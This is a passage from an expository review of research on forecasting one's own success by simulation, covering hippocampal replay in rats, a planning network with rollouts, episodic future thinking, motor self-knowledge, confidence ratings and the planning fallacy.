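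Predicting how a first attempt will go requires simulating something new, as when a climber studies a route she has never touched. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues, 2015) tested whether rats' place cells trace paths through places the animals have seen but not entered. Four rats ran up and down the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of the two arms. The experimenter then put food in one arm, where the rat could see it, and let the animal rest for at least an hour. Finally, the experimenter removed the barrier and recorded the order in which the cells fired as the rats ran through both arms.

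The researchers then looked for the same order in the earlier rest period. For the arm with food, they found it in 120 of 1,628 bursts of activity (7.4%), compared with 4.9% expected by chance. That is roughly 40 more bursts than expected across the four animals. The rate was about chance for the other arm (4.4%) and for the food arm before the rats had seen the track.

The paper's reviewers pointed out that backward sequences were as common as forward ones, which is odd if the cells were tracing a route towards the food. They added that earlier studies had found such sequences in rats that had not seen the new place and had no reason to care about it. The hippocampus might store ready-made sequences and later assign one to the new arm, in which case the order would have existed before the rat knew anything about the arm. That alone would not explain why the matches increased only after the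 rats saw the food, and only for that arm. Most of this activity also occurred while the rats rested, long before they had a choice to make.

*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) decoded hippocampal activity in the three seconds before animals left a starting well and reported that the sequences differed depending on where the animal was about to go. Earlier experiments had mostly kept the goal fixed or given each goal its own route, which made it hard to tell whether the goal itself affected the sequence.

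### Whether replay predicts the choice

If rats use replay to choose, it should be related to what they do next. In *Hippocampal SWR Activity Predicts Correct Decisions during the Initial Learning*, Singer, Carr and colleagues (2013) recorded five rats as they learned a W-shaped track. The rats earned rewards by alternating between the left and right arms, returning to the centre arm after each visit, so on leaving the centre they had to remember which side they had visited last. The researchers measured how many pairs of place cells fired together in the ripples before each choice.

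While the rats were learning, more pairs fired together before correct choices than before mistakes. A statistical model using only the share of active pairs predicted whether the next choice would be correct with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The result of the previous trial predicted it with 56% accuracy, because rats tended to choose correctly after a mistake.

So experimenters can predict a rat's success slightly better from its ripples than from its last result, but this doesn't show that the rat makes such a prediction itself. Joint firing might help the rat choose correctly by helping it remember where it has been, without giving it any sense of its chances. Attention might also strengthen a rat's ripples and improve its choices. The researchers ruled out simpler explanations, such as longer waits at the well before correct choices, but attention is harder to rule out.

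The replayed paths were less predictive than the amount of joint firing. Before correct choices, the rats' cells traced both the arm the rats were about to enter and the one they were about to reject. This is compatible with planning, since comparing two options might well involve running through both, but it makes a single replayed path a poor guide to the choice. In another experiment, cited by Gillespie and colleagues, rats replayed a place associated with something unpleasant and then avoided it.

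Gillespie and colleagues therefore looked for an influence in either direction. Four rats searched a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward at any time. A rat had to find that arm, keep returning to it for 4 to 15 rewards, and search again when the reward moved. Before each choice it waited at a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan. Between 35% and 47% of ripples, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze away from the animal.

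Replay of an arm did not change how likely the rat was to visit it. The cells more often replayed arms where the rat had been rewarded many times, even after the food had moved, and arms it had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories for later use and does not guide the next choice.

This is good evidence against the idea that rats generally choose by replaying their options. It also suggests another interpretation of the open-arena results. The rat was heading to the home well, but it had also eaten there many times that day, so replay of past rewards would often end there too. In the eight-arm maze, old and new goals were in different places. However, past rewards do not explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences matched the rat's route when it went elsewhere.

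Training may explain some of the disagreement. The link in Singer and colleagues' study weakened once the rats had mastered the track, and Gillespie and colleagues studied rats that already knew their task well. *Goal Location Beta Oscillations and Sharp Wave–Ripples Are Complementary Markers* (2026) likewise reports that ripples became smaller and less frequent over days of training on two tasks. But Pfeiffer and Foster's rats were also well trained, although their goal moved every day.

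Correlations of this kind cannot show whether replay affects behaviour, so some researchers have interrupted the ripples. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, cut them short while rats learned to alternate between places, and the rats did worse throughout training. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (2024) found no such harm in three experiments in which animals already knew the general task and had only to remember new places or their order. It concludes that waking replay does not matter for immediate behaviour and may instead have slow effects that add up over time. Interrupting a ripple also removes everything in it, whichever path the cells would have traced, so even a clear deficit would not show that the rat had been comparing routes.

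*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new paths to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus, so they may not need it for every new route.

A sequence that runs ahead of the rat does not mean that the rat is about to choose correctly. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), the decoded paths extended further ahead of rats as they learned a reward's location over repeated trials. The sequences differed between correct and error trials in other ways, but this increase was similar in both.

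### Replay in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a person's hippocampus, so most look for human replay from outside the head. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce, millisecond by millisecond, but it cannot pick out single cells. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked around this limit by building paths out of pictures.

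Participants first looked at 12 pictures one at a time, and the researchers trained a program to recognise each picture from the sensor readings 200 milliseconds after it appeared. They then applied the program to the period before each choice, when none of these pictures was on the screen, to measure how strongly the readings at each moment resembled the response to each picture. If people run through a path in order, a trace of one picture should tend to precede a trace of the next by a regular delay. The researchers found a delay of about 70 milliseconds and compared the strength of this pattern with its strength after they shuffled the pictures among the paths.

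The task had two "worlds", each with two paths of three pictures. Each path ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. Each world also had two starting screens, with different shapes that led to the same two paths. When people returned to a world through the other starting screen, they could use the last reward there only if they worked out which of the new shapes led to the same path. Planning was more useful on these trials, and replay of that world's paths was stronger. Replay of the other world's paths did not change. After people saw their reward, there was more replay of the paths they had visited less in the recent past. This is what one would expect if the brain were refreshing memories at risk of fading.

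The same brain may thus use replay for both planning and memory at different times, which makes the conflict among the rat studies less surprising. The planning result is still an average, based on a measure that summarises each waiting period and combines both available paths, so it cannot show that someone mentally ran through a particular path on a particular trial and chose it for that reason. People could also be sure of following the path successfully, because each shape always led to the same pictures. They could be uncertain only about the number of points at the end.

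Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, scanned 23 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen and is too slow to detect replay. Participants planned routes through two virtual zoos they had memorised. During planning, hippocampal activity was more similar for two routes with the same goal than for two routes that shared a beginning but led to different goals. Participants reached their goal about 94% of the time, and the analysis included only trials in which they then made the right moves, so it could not show whether hippocampal activity differed before a failure.

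### A network that learns when to simulate

People pause to think even when they already have all the information they will get. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) uses a computer model to explain when such pauses help. For the study, 94 people first played an online maze game on a grid of 16 squares. In each 20-second round, players found a hidden reward, then were moved to a random square and had to return to the reward. They repeated the return trip as many times as they could before the round ended. Thinking took time that they could have spent moving. People thought longest before the first step of a trip and when they were far from the goal.

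The model is a neural network that plays the same game. At each point it can take a step, which uses 400 milliseconds of the round, or run a rollout, which uses 120. In a rollout, the network's policy picks the moves and a learned world model predicts where they lead. The rollout ends after eight moves, or sooner if the network predicts that it has reached the goal.

The network then receives the simulated moves as a new input, with a signal for whether they reached the goal. This input changes the network's internal activity, which sets the probabilities of its next action. For example, if the network is equally likely to go left or up, and a rollout that starts with left fails to reach the goal, the network becomes less likely to go left and more likely to go up. A rollout that reaches the goal makes its moves more likely. The strengths of the network's connections do not change, so a rollout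 can affect the very next step without slow relearning.

A rollout gives the network no new information, so Lee and colleagues' limit allows this kind of benefit. Over millions of practice rounds, the network learned on its own when a rollout was worth the time. It then used rollouts for about 30% of its actions, most often in situations where people thought longest.

Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze and found that the rats' replays closely resembled the network's rollouts in the paths they traced and in how they related to behaviour. Some of this resemblance is by design, because the researchers modelled rollouts on forward replay. The model shows that replay could improve the next decision in this way, but not that it does so in rats.

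The network has nearly everything it needs to forecast its own success by simulation. It has a starting state and a world model, its own policy serves as an accurate self-model, and it checks whether each rollout reaches the goal. But it uses the result only to adjust its next step, not to calculate a probability of success. Counting successes over many rollouts would give a probability, but it might be inaccurate because every rollout relies on the network's single best guess about where the goal is. The network also estimates how much reward is still to come, but it can do that without a rollout.

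If rats sampled their own policy like this, a rat that picks the correct arm 80% of the time should replay that arm in about 80% of its sequences. Singer and colleagues mostly found no reliable preference for the correct arm in replay, although they had few ripples to analyze, and a preference did appear when rats first performed very well on their second track. On this evidence, counting a rat's replays would be a poor way to estimate how often it will choose correctly.

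### From a path to a chance of success

The hippocampus does contain signals that look more like a chance of success. *Remembering rewarding futures* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes rats that chose between two places where water appeared with different probabilities that changed from time to time. Some cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, fired more or less depending on the value of going left. When every reward is the same size, the value of an option is essentially the chance of getting a reward.

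The experimenters calculated these values from each rat's earlier choices and rewards, not from replay. A rat could arrive at the same values just by tracking how often each side had given a reward, which is an outside view. Jung and colleagues connect replay to these values in a model they call speculative. In this model, a neighbouring region, CA3, generates possible paths, and CA1 strengthens those likely to lead to reward. This process would happen mostly while the animal rests, so it is closer to how some learning programs practise on simulated experience between real actions than to a forecast before a choice.

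A decoder built from a map of positions can return only positions. If a rat's brain also simulated a slip, a blocked passage or an empty feeder, the decoder would still show only a path. Replay can therefore provide evidence that a brain runs through possible routes, as it does in at least some conditions, but it does not show whether the animal estimates its chance of completing any of them.

To find out, researchers would need routes that an animal sometimes fails to complete, such as one with a gap it cannot always jump. They would also need a sign of its confidence before it sets off, such as whether it gives up a small guaranteed reward to make the attempt. They could then check whether replay before the attempt predicts that decision better than the animal's past results on the same jump do, and whether interrupting the replay changes the decision.

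## Experiments on imagining the future

People, unlike rats, can describe what they imagine and rate how likely it seems. Psychologists use the term "episodic future thinking" for imagining a specific event in one's own future, such as next Saturday's climb rather than climbing in general. They have studied what people draw on to imagine such events, and whether imagining an event changes how likely people think it is.

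### Patients who struggle to imagine a scene

Some of the first evidence came from people with amnesia. The patient H.M. became severely amnesic after surgeons removed his hippocampus and some surrounding tissue. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when asked what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". Other early patients also had trouble imagining the future, but their brain damage was widespread, so nobody could tell which damaged area was responsible.

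*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) compared five amnesic patients, who had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, with ten healthy people. Everyone imagined and described ten scenes, such as a beach, a museum or a future meeting with a friend. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients' scenes averaged 27.5 and the healthy group's averaged 45.1. The patients mentioned less than half as many spatial details and tended to describe separate images instead of a whole place.

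Yet the patients found the task no harder than the healthy group did, and they rated the vividness of their scenes and their sense of being there about as highly. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have used the rating scales differently, and the patients did report the fragmentation when asked about it in a questionnaire. Still, vividness is evidently a poor guide to how much an imagined scene contains, so it is a weak reason to trust a forecast based on that scene.

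The patients' difficulty may be in putting a scene together rather than in finding things to put in it, because one patient's score did not improve when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells that suited the scene.

However, one of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as healthy people did. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, report that he had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but that the remaining tissue was still active during brain scanning, so it may have been enough for the task. Researchers also disagree about H.C., who has had hippocampal damage since early in life. The review *From memory to prospection* describes a case study in which she could not generate future events, while *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she could. Most of the studies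 that found intact imagination either tested people with early damage, whose brains may have had time to adapt, or let patients choose what to imagine.

Amnesic patients can also reason about possibilities. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients two tasks about how events might have gone differently that did not depend on personal memories. The patients did about as well as healthy people, so someone who cannot picture a coherent scene may still be able to work out what could go wrong.

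### Futures built from memories

In healthy people, imagining the future activates much of the same brain network as remembering the past, as D'Argembeau describes. This overlap alone is weak evidence that the two work alike, because one brain region can contribute to many tasks. But imagined and remembered events are also both more detailed when they are pleasant or close to the present, though imagined events usually contain less detail. The vividness of an imagined event depends largely on how familiar its place, people and objects are. A climber may therefore picture a route at her local crag more clearly than one abroad, regardless of which she is more likely to finish.

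The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis to explain the resemblance. It holds that people imagine a future event by retrieving and recombining details of past events. The climber might combine the feel of one route's holds with the steepness of another and the tiredness she felt last week. Hassabis and colleagues put more emphasis on space, and suggest that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting in which these details fit together.

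If the hypothesis is right, gaps and errors in memory should carry over into the simulation. A climber who has never touched wet rock has to imagine it from her experience of dry rock and whatever she has heard. If she remembers an old route as easier than it was, she will imagine the new one as easier too. Recombining memories can also join details that don't belong together, such as her fitness last summer and a route she will climb this winter.

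Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen (2026) note in *Morality across time* that imagined futures tend to be more positive than memories. The hypothesis doesn't by itself predict this optimism, since someone who mostly remembers failures should imagine failing. One explanation Messina and colleagues discuss is that people think about the future largely in terms of their goals.

Plans seem to enter people's simulations easily. In *Spontaneous Activation of Event Details in Episodic Future Simulation*, Ito, Terasawa and colleagues (2019) had students memorise the steps of brewing coffee and of making a sandwich, and told them which task they would do at a session the following week. The students then imagined that day up to the moment they reached the laboratory. Afterwards they recognised words from the planned task slightly faster than words from the other, although they had not been picturing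 the task itself. In two further experiments, this happened when people imagined approaching the session but not when they imagined a different day. Obstacles that people haven't planned for may not come to mind as easily.

Memory can also distort a forecast later. *Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people imagined positive, negative and neutral events, and a day later remembered the negative ones least well. Suppose the climber imagines ten attempts, of which five succeed. If the next day she remembers four of the successes but only two of the falls, the attempts she remembers will imply a 67% chance of success instead of 50%.

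### Four faults in imagined events

Gilbert and Wilson (2007), in *Prospection*, identify four faults in how people imagine future events. They wanted to explain why people mispredict how those events will make them feel, so applying the faults to forecasts of success extends their argument.

People often build imagined events from unrepresentative memories. In Gilbert and Wilson's example, people asked to imagine missing a train tend to remember their worst experience of missing one instead of a typical one. This makes forecasts less reliable, but the errors can go in either direction. A climber will be too pessimistic if she thinks of her most frightening fall and too optimistic if she thinks of her best day.

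People also imagine only the essentials of an event. Someone picturing an evening at the theatre leaves out its incidental parts, and a climber might picture the hard moves but not clipping the rope or finding the way down. In the earlier 50-step task, where each step goes right 98% of the time, the real chance of success is 36%, but someone who imagines only the ten steps that seem important will forecast 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%. Leaving out steps that can go wrong always raises such a forecast, although a climber might also leave out something helpful, such as a ledge where she can rest.

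A third fault is that people picture only a few moments of an event, often the early ones. A climber who pictures only the first moves, when her arms are fresh, will be too hopeful about a route that gets harder and too pessimistic about one that starts with its hardest move. A student who pictures the first evening of revision but not the third week will probably overestimate how much he will do.

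Finally, people imagine future events out of context, substituting their present circumstances for the future ones. The climber makes her forecast on the ground, rested and unafraid. If she makes it in the evening after a long day, her tiredness could make tomorrow's route seem harder than it will be.

Predictions about feelings are easier to check than many other forecasts, because researchers can arrange the event and ask people how they feel. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* did this with virtual reality and found that people had predicted stronger emotions than they later felt. The results only partly support Gilbert and Wilson's model. Also, someone who overestimates how happy they will be at the top of a climb does not necessarily overestimate their chance of getting there.

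### Whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge an event to be likely when they can easily imagine it, which they called the simulation heuristic. People using it estimate their chance of success by how easily they can imagine succeeding once. But an event can be easy to imagine for reasons that have little to do with its probability. If the climber has watched a video of a friend finishing the route, she can easily picture finishing it, even though the video hasn't made her any stronger.

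Szpunar and Schacter reported in 2013 that imagining a future event repeatedly made it seem more plausible. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* later found the same pattern. Participants gave events they had imagined often an average plausibility rating of 2.93, compared with 2.60 for events they had imagined less often. The often-imagined events also seemed more detailed.

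This seems unlikely to make forecasts more accurate in general. The comparison averaged over imagined positive, negative and neutral events. If one climber repeatedly imagines finishing a route, an equally able climber repeatedly imagines falling off it, and each comes to find her own version more plausible, their forecasts can't both have become more accurate. Someone who imagines an attempt again may notice a problem she missed, but then her estimate should sometimes fall.

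Repeated imaginings of the same event are probably not independent either. *Re-Imagining the Future* reports that hippocampal activity decreased as people imagined the same event again, while the event kept its core and gained a little detail. In the later repetitions, people may have been mostly remembering what they first imagined. If so, a person would learn little more about their chance of success from imagining an event ten times than from imagining it once, even if the repetition made them feel surer.

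Imagining an event in more detail does not always raise expectations. *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking* (Hallford, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) asked 54 people to choose five enjoyable future activities and rate them. Interviewers later questioned them about each activity by telephone. One session covered the people, objects and actions involved, and another covered the layout of the place. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 9.

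| | Before the interviews | After questions on people, objects and actions | After questions on layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail and vividness | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Control over the activity | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Likelihood of doing it | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The activities became more vivid and seemed easier to control, but people didn't think they were any more likely to do them. This counts against a simple version of the simulation heuristic. However, the participants had chosen plausible activities and already thought they would probably do them, so their estimates had less room to rise. Experiments have found clearer effects when people estimate their own physical abilities. Those who first imagined the performance gave higher estimates, perhaps because imagining it made it feel familiar.

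People might also raise their ratings because they guess what the experimenter hopes to find. In *The implicit power of positive thinking*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by measuring reaction times. Students saw phrases such as "I expect" with a word such as "success" or "failure". They answered true or false as an optimist would in some blocks and as a pessimist would in others. Faster answers in the optimistic blocks gave a higher score. Between tests, 36 students spent 15 seconds at a time imagining positive future events, while 37 others imagined neutral scenes such as an airport's baggage area.

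The students who had imagined positive events improved relative to the others on one of four kinds of trial, those that paired "I don't expect" with something bad. Ten minutes later the difference was no longer significant. The brief effect is also doubtful, because the groups had started at different levels on those trials. The positive group rose from 0.05 to 0.26 and the neutral group fell from 0.27 to 0.12. If the starting gap was partly due to chance, both groups would tend to move back towards the average whatever they imagined. Scores on the four kinds of trial were also uncorrelated, so they may not have measured a single kind of optimism.

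Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a forecast of one's own success in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*. They asked 187 students to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely they were to achieve each of their nine most important goals. One group then repeatedly imagined scenes of achieving these goals, such as walking across a stage to collect a degree. The other groups imagined unrelated positive events, imagined neutral scenes, or searched for rotated letters on a screen.

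Immediately afterwards, the groups did not differ in how likely they thought success was. Ten minutes later, the students who had imagined achieving their goals rated success 0.31 points less likely than the letter-search group did, in a statistical model that adjusted for how emotional each student had found the task. That adjustment probably explains the lower ratings. Students rated the goal task about 3.5 points more emotional than the letter search, and in the model each of those points was associated with a likelihood rating 0.08 points higher. That amounts to about 0.28 points, which nearly cancels the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that imagining success had little effect on the ratings than that it lowered them.

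Students with more symptoms of depression came to feel more in control of their goals after imagining their own successes, and also after imagining unrelated positive events. The unrelated events contained nothing about how to reach a particular goal, so a general improvement in outlook explains this better than new insight into the goals. The imagined successes also contained little about how to reach the goals, because a student who pictures graduating doesn't picture the exams that come first.

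### Imagining that changes the result

A person's simulation can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. Pham and Taylor (1999), in *From Thought to Action*, had first-year university students do a mental exercise for five to seven days before a midterm exam. Some imagined practising good study habits, others imagined getting a good grade, and a third group imagined both. A control group only monitored itself. Imagining good study habits led students to study more and get better marks. Better planning and lower anxiety accounted statistically for the better marks.

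The process exercise may have worked partly by reminding students to study each day. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the control group's self-monitoring was also a kind of reminder, though picturing oneself sitting down with notes is a more specific prompt than self-monitoring alone.

Later results are less consistent. In one experiment, both kinds of imagining improved students' essays on the topic they had expected. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, which pools many experiments, finds that mental simulation has a positive effect on behaviour overall, but that the effect depends on the kind of simulation. It also points out that researchers classify simulations by the instructions they give, so when those instructions aren't detailed, people may imagine an idealised performance without the researchers knowing.

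Imagining a good outcome risks making people overconfident. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes earlier findings that it sometimes raises people's motivation and belief in their own ability without changing what they do. Suppose a student correctly estimates that she has a 60% chance of passing an exam. If imagining a good grade raises her estimate to 70% but she studies no more than before, she is now overconfident by 10 percentage points. If she instead imagines studying, and this raises her real chance to 70% while her estimate stays at 60%, she is underconfident by the same amount but more likely to pass.

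To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record both the expectation and the result. The experiments on repeated and positive imagining mostly recorded only expectations. They can show that imagining changes what people expect, particularly when participants are randomly assigned what to imagine. Without results, though, they can't show whether a higher expectation corrected someone's pessimism or made them too optimistic.

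In *On the Dangers of Overthinking* (Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski, 2025), psychology students in Poland wrote down their thoughts about doing well in an exam about three weeks before taking it, and rated their chance of success from 1 to 7. Of the 61 students analysed, 29 had written only about the result they wanted, and 32 had gone on to mention obstacles. Earlier research suggested that considering obstacles after the desired result, which psychologists call mental contrasting, brings people's performance closer to their expectations.

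It did not do so here. Across all 61 students, the correlation between expected success and exam marks was 0.21, too weak in a group of this size to rule out no relationship. The average mark was nearly 80%, which left confident students little room to score above the rest. The students also chose whether to write about obstacles, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A more basic weakness of the comparison as a test of accuracy is that the students rated their chance of succeeding "at the level you would like", but the researchers did not ask what level that was. A student who hoped for 60% and scored 65% would have succeeded, while one who hoped for 95% and scored 85% would not.

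## Human forecasts checked against performance

People's forecasts are easiest to check when the task is short. A person can try to touch a target on a screen hundreds of times in an hour, and each hit or miss is clear, so researchers can measure the true chance of success and compare the forecast with it. But a student writes only one honours thesis, and researchers can tell little from one late thesis about whether the forecast was sensible. For long tasks, they have to average over many people.

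### Aiming at a target

Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, trained 18 people to touch a circular target on a screen within a time limit. Everyone's touches scattered around the centre of the target more vertically than horizontally, typically 1.44 times as much. The participants then saw pairs of targets, a rectangle and a circle, and chose the one they thought would be easier to hit. They did not touch either target while choosing, but they knew they would later try to hit a few of their chosen targets for money.

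The researchers adjusted the size of the circle until the person chose it about as often as the rectangle. Someone who knows that her touches scatter vertically should judge an upright rectangle easier to hit than the same rectangle on its side, so she should match the upright one with a larger circle. If she instead assumes that her touches scatter equally in every direction, she should match both rectangles with circles of the same size.

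Ten of the 18 participants chose as though they had a fairly good idea of how widely their touches scattered overall, though six of them were measurably off. All ten underestimated how much their scatter was stretched vertically, and eight of them showed no sign of knowing about the stretch. The remaining eight participants apparently just picked the target with the larger area, which is the right rule only for someone whose touches scatter so widely that they are equally likely to land anywhere near the target.

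Suppose a woman's touches have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres sideways and 5.76 millimetres vertically, and the target measures 8 by 20 millimetres. She will hit it 63% of the time when it stands upright and 51% of the time when it lies on its side. If she ignores the vertical stretch and assumes the same overall scatter, spread equally in both directions, she will forecast 55% for both. In the experiment, extensive practice did not correct this kind of mistake in people's self-models.

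People only had to say which target was easier, so the experiment could test their self-models even if they are bad at estimating their chances numerically. It is less informative about simulation, because the people who compared areas did not need to imagine a movement. The others may have imagined reaching for each target, or learned from practice roughly how big a target they can hit.

Earlier experiments had seemed to show that people know their own aim very well. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, in which people earned 100 points for touching a green circle and lost 100 or 500 points for touching a red circle that partly overlapped it. The best place to aim depends on how much a person's touches scatter. People shifted their aim away from the red circle and earned between 92% and 107% of what the best aiming point should earn on average. Luck presumably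 explains the figures above 100%.

Aiming well is a weak test of whether people know their own accuracy, because they can act almost perfectly with a faulty self-model. Zhang and colleagues simulated a player who wrongly believes that his touches land evenly within a fixed circle. He still aimed within about a millimetre of the best point and earned 97% of the maximum. Similarly, MuZero plays well with a learned model that misjudges unfamiliar policies.

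*Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (Hudson, Tassinari and Landy, 2010) used a similar game with nine people but changed how much their errors varied. On some trials, when the hand was halfway to the screen, the background drifted left or right and pulled the hand with it. The players could not predict the direction or correct the movement in time. In eight of them, the variance of the sideways errors rose to between 2.5 and 3.8 times its earlier value, while the vertical errors stayed about the same.

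A player who had learned this should have kept further away from a penalty circle at the side, but not from one above or below. Instead, these players kept the same extra distance in every direction, which was about right for someone whose larger errors were equally likely to go any way. They had learned the size of their errors but ignored the direction. The drift did not disturb the ninth person's hand, and that person's aim did not change, which suggests that the others were responding to their own errors and not simply to the moving background.

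### Calling a free throw

In *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws* (Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues, 2025), nineteen players with an average of 11 years' training each took 500 free throws. On every second throw, goggles went dark as the ball left the player's hand, and white noise in the headphones covered the sound of the ball. The player then called "hit" or "miss".

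The players made these calls after throwing, so the experiment tests whether they can judge a movement already under way, not whether they could have forecast the throw before starting it.

The players scored on 63% of throws, and their calls matched the results more often than they would have by chance. Converting the average scores back into percentages gives a player who calls "hit" after about 69% of successful throws and 56% of misses. Such a player is right about 60% of the time, compared with 54% if the calls were unrelated to the throws. A player who called every throw a hit would do slightly better, at 63%.

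Better shooters called "hit" more readily, which is reasonable because they score more often, but they were no better than weaker shooters at telling their hits from their misses. Junge-Bornholt and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts the result from the commands it sends to the muscles and from the feel of the movement. They point out that noticing one unusual feature of the throw would not be enough, since a slightly wrong angle can still produce a hit if the speed compensates. This would be a kind of simulation, though a very brief one that starts from a throw the player has already made. However, the players' accuracy was modest enough that they might have been noticing only the throws that felt obviously bad.

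### Confidence before an answer

In the perception experiments described earlier, people's confidence before a trial did not predict whether they would get it right. The experiments also provide some evidence of what those confidence ratings were based on.

Fleming and colleagues analysed the ratings of 39 people who compared dots. During practice these people learned whether their answers were right, but in the main experiment they did not. Payment depended on the ratings in a way that made honesty the best strategy. The advance ratings followed people's recent confidence more closely than their recent accuracy. A simple formula described this well:

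new forecast = old forecast + 0.23 × (confidence in the latest answer − old forecast).

Someone who forecast 0.70 and then felt 0.90 sure of an answer would raise the forecast to about 0.75. With this formula, the ten most recent answers determine about 93% of the forecast. Because the task's difficulty stayed constant, people would have done better to average over the whole session.

Forecasting in this way resembles taking an outside view, except that people rely on their impressions of past success instead of their actual successes. This lets overconfidence persist, because a person who is too sure after each answer will become too sure before the next one, and nothing in the task corrects them. People were overconfident both before and after answering, and those who were more overconfident before tended to be more overconfident after.

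Some participants' advance ratings predicted their performance better than chance. Fleming and colleagues suggest that a person who predicts success may pay more attention on the next trial and so make the prediction come true.

Otomo and Kawachi asked whether people forecast a group of trials better than a single one. Each of their 26 participants completed 600 trials, looking for a higher-contrast patch among six striped patches. They rated their confidence about either one trial or a group of five. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose when a person's confidence was one standard deviation higher than usual for them. A value of 1 means that confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct.

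| | One trial | Five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Confidence after | 1.82 | 1.28 |

Neither advance value differs reliably from 1. The advance ratings again followed recent confidence, but neither recent confidence nor recent accuracy predicted how well the person would do next. Otomo and Kawachi consider it plausible that people forecast poorly because they had not yet seen the patches. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not vary how much people knew when they made an advance rating.

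The anagram experiment in *But I Was So Sure!* varied when people rated their confidence. People worked on each anagram for 20 seconds, then briefly saw a word and judged whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence before seeing the word, another after seeing it but before answering, and a third after answering. Among the 86 people analyzed, each step up the four-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3 in the first group, 1.5 in the second and 1.9 in the third. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the second and third was barely significant.

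For anagrams, even the earliest confidence ratings were informative, unlike those for dots and patches. This is probably because people had already spent 20 seconds on the anagram and often knew whether they had solved it. Someone who has the solution in mind can be confident of recognising it without imagining doing so. So advance confidence can be useful when people have seen the problem, even without any simulation.

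### When the work will be finished

For longer tasks, people usually predict a finish date or a duration. They often expect to finish sooner than they do, even when they know similar work has run late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students near the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study period had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

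In two further studies, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks, such as writing essays or lab reports, fixing a bicycle or cleaning a flat. They also said how sure they were of finishing by then. The averages in days include only people who finished.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Stated confidence | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | not asked | 29.7% |
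| School project | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Task outside school | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| School project, later study | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 83.5% | 43.6% |

The last two columns compare people's stated chance of success with how often they succeeded, and their confidence was too high by 27 to 40 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on how strictly success is defined. In the later study, students were badly overconfident about meeting their own schedule, but they finished only about a day behind it on average, and 75% still finished before the deadline.

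Students who expected to take longer on their thesis generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor could have used the predictions to guess who would finish first, but would have needed to add about three weeks to each prediction to estimate the completion date.

In the later study, 78 students said every thought aloud while they made their prediction. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about plans and how the work would go, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past projects. This is some of the most direct evidence that people run through a task when they forecast it, though these students mostly imagined every step working.

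The recordings do not prove that this imagined version produced the predicted date. Students hardly ever mentioned the deadline, yet their predictions correlated with it at 0.87, so something can evidently have a strong influence on a forecast without being mentioned. What the students talked about was also unrelated to their accuracy, but nearly all of them talked about plans, so there was little variation to compare.

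People are not always as optimistic about how long shorter tasks will take. In *Self-regulation of time*, Brady, Wolters and Yu (2022) had 210 students choose an academic task they expected to finish in one sitting. The students predicted 126 minutes on average and reported taking 124. About 47% underestimated the time, 32% overestimated it and 21% reported exactly the time they had predicted.

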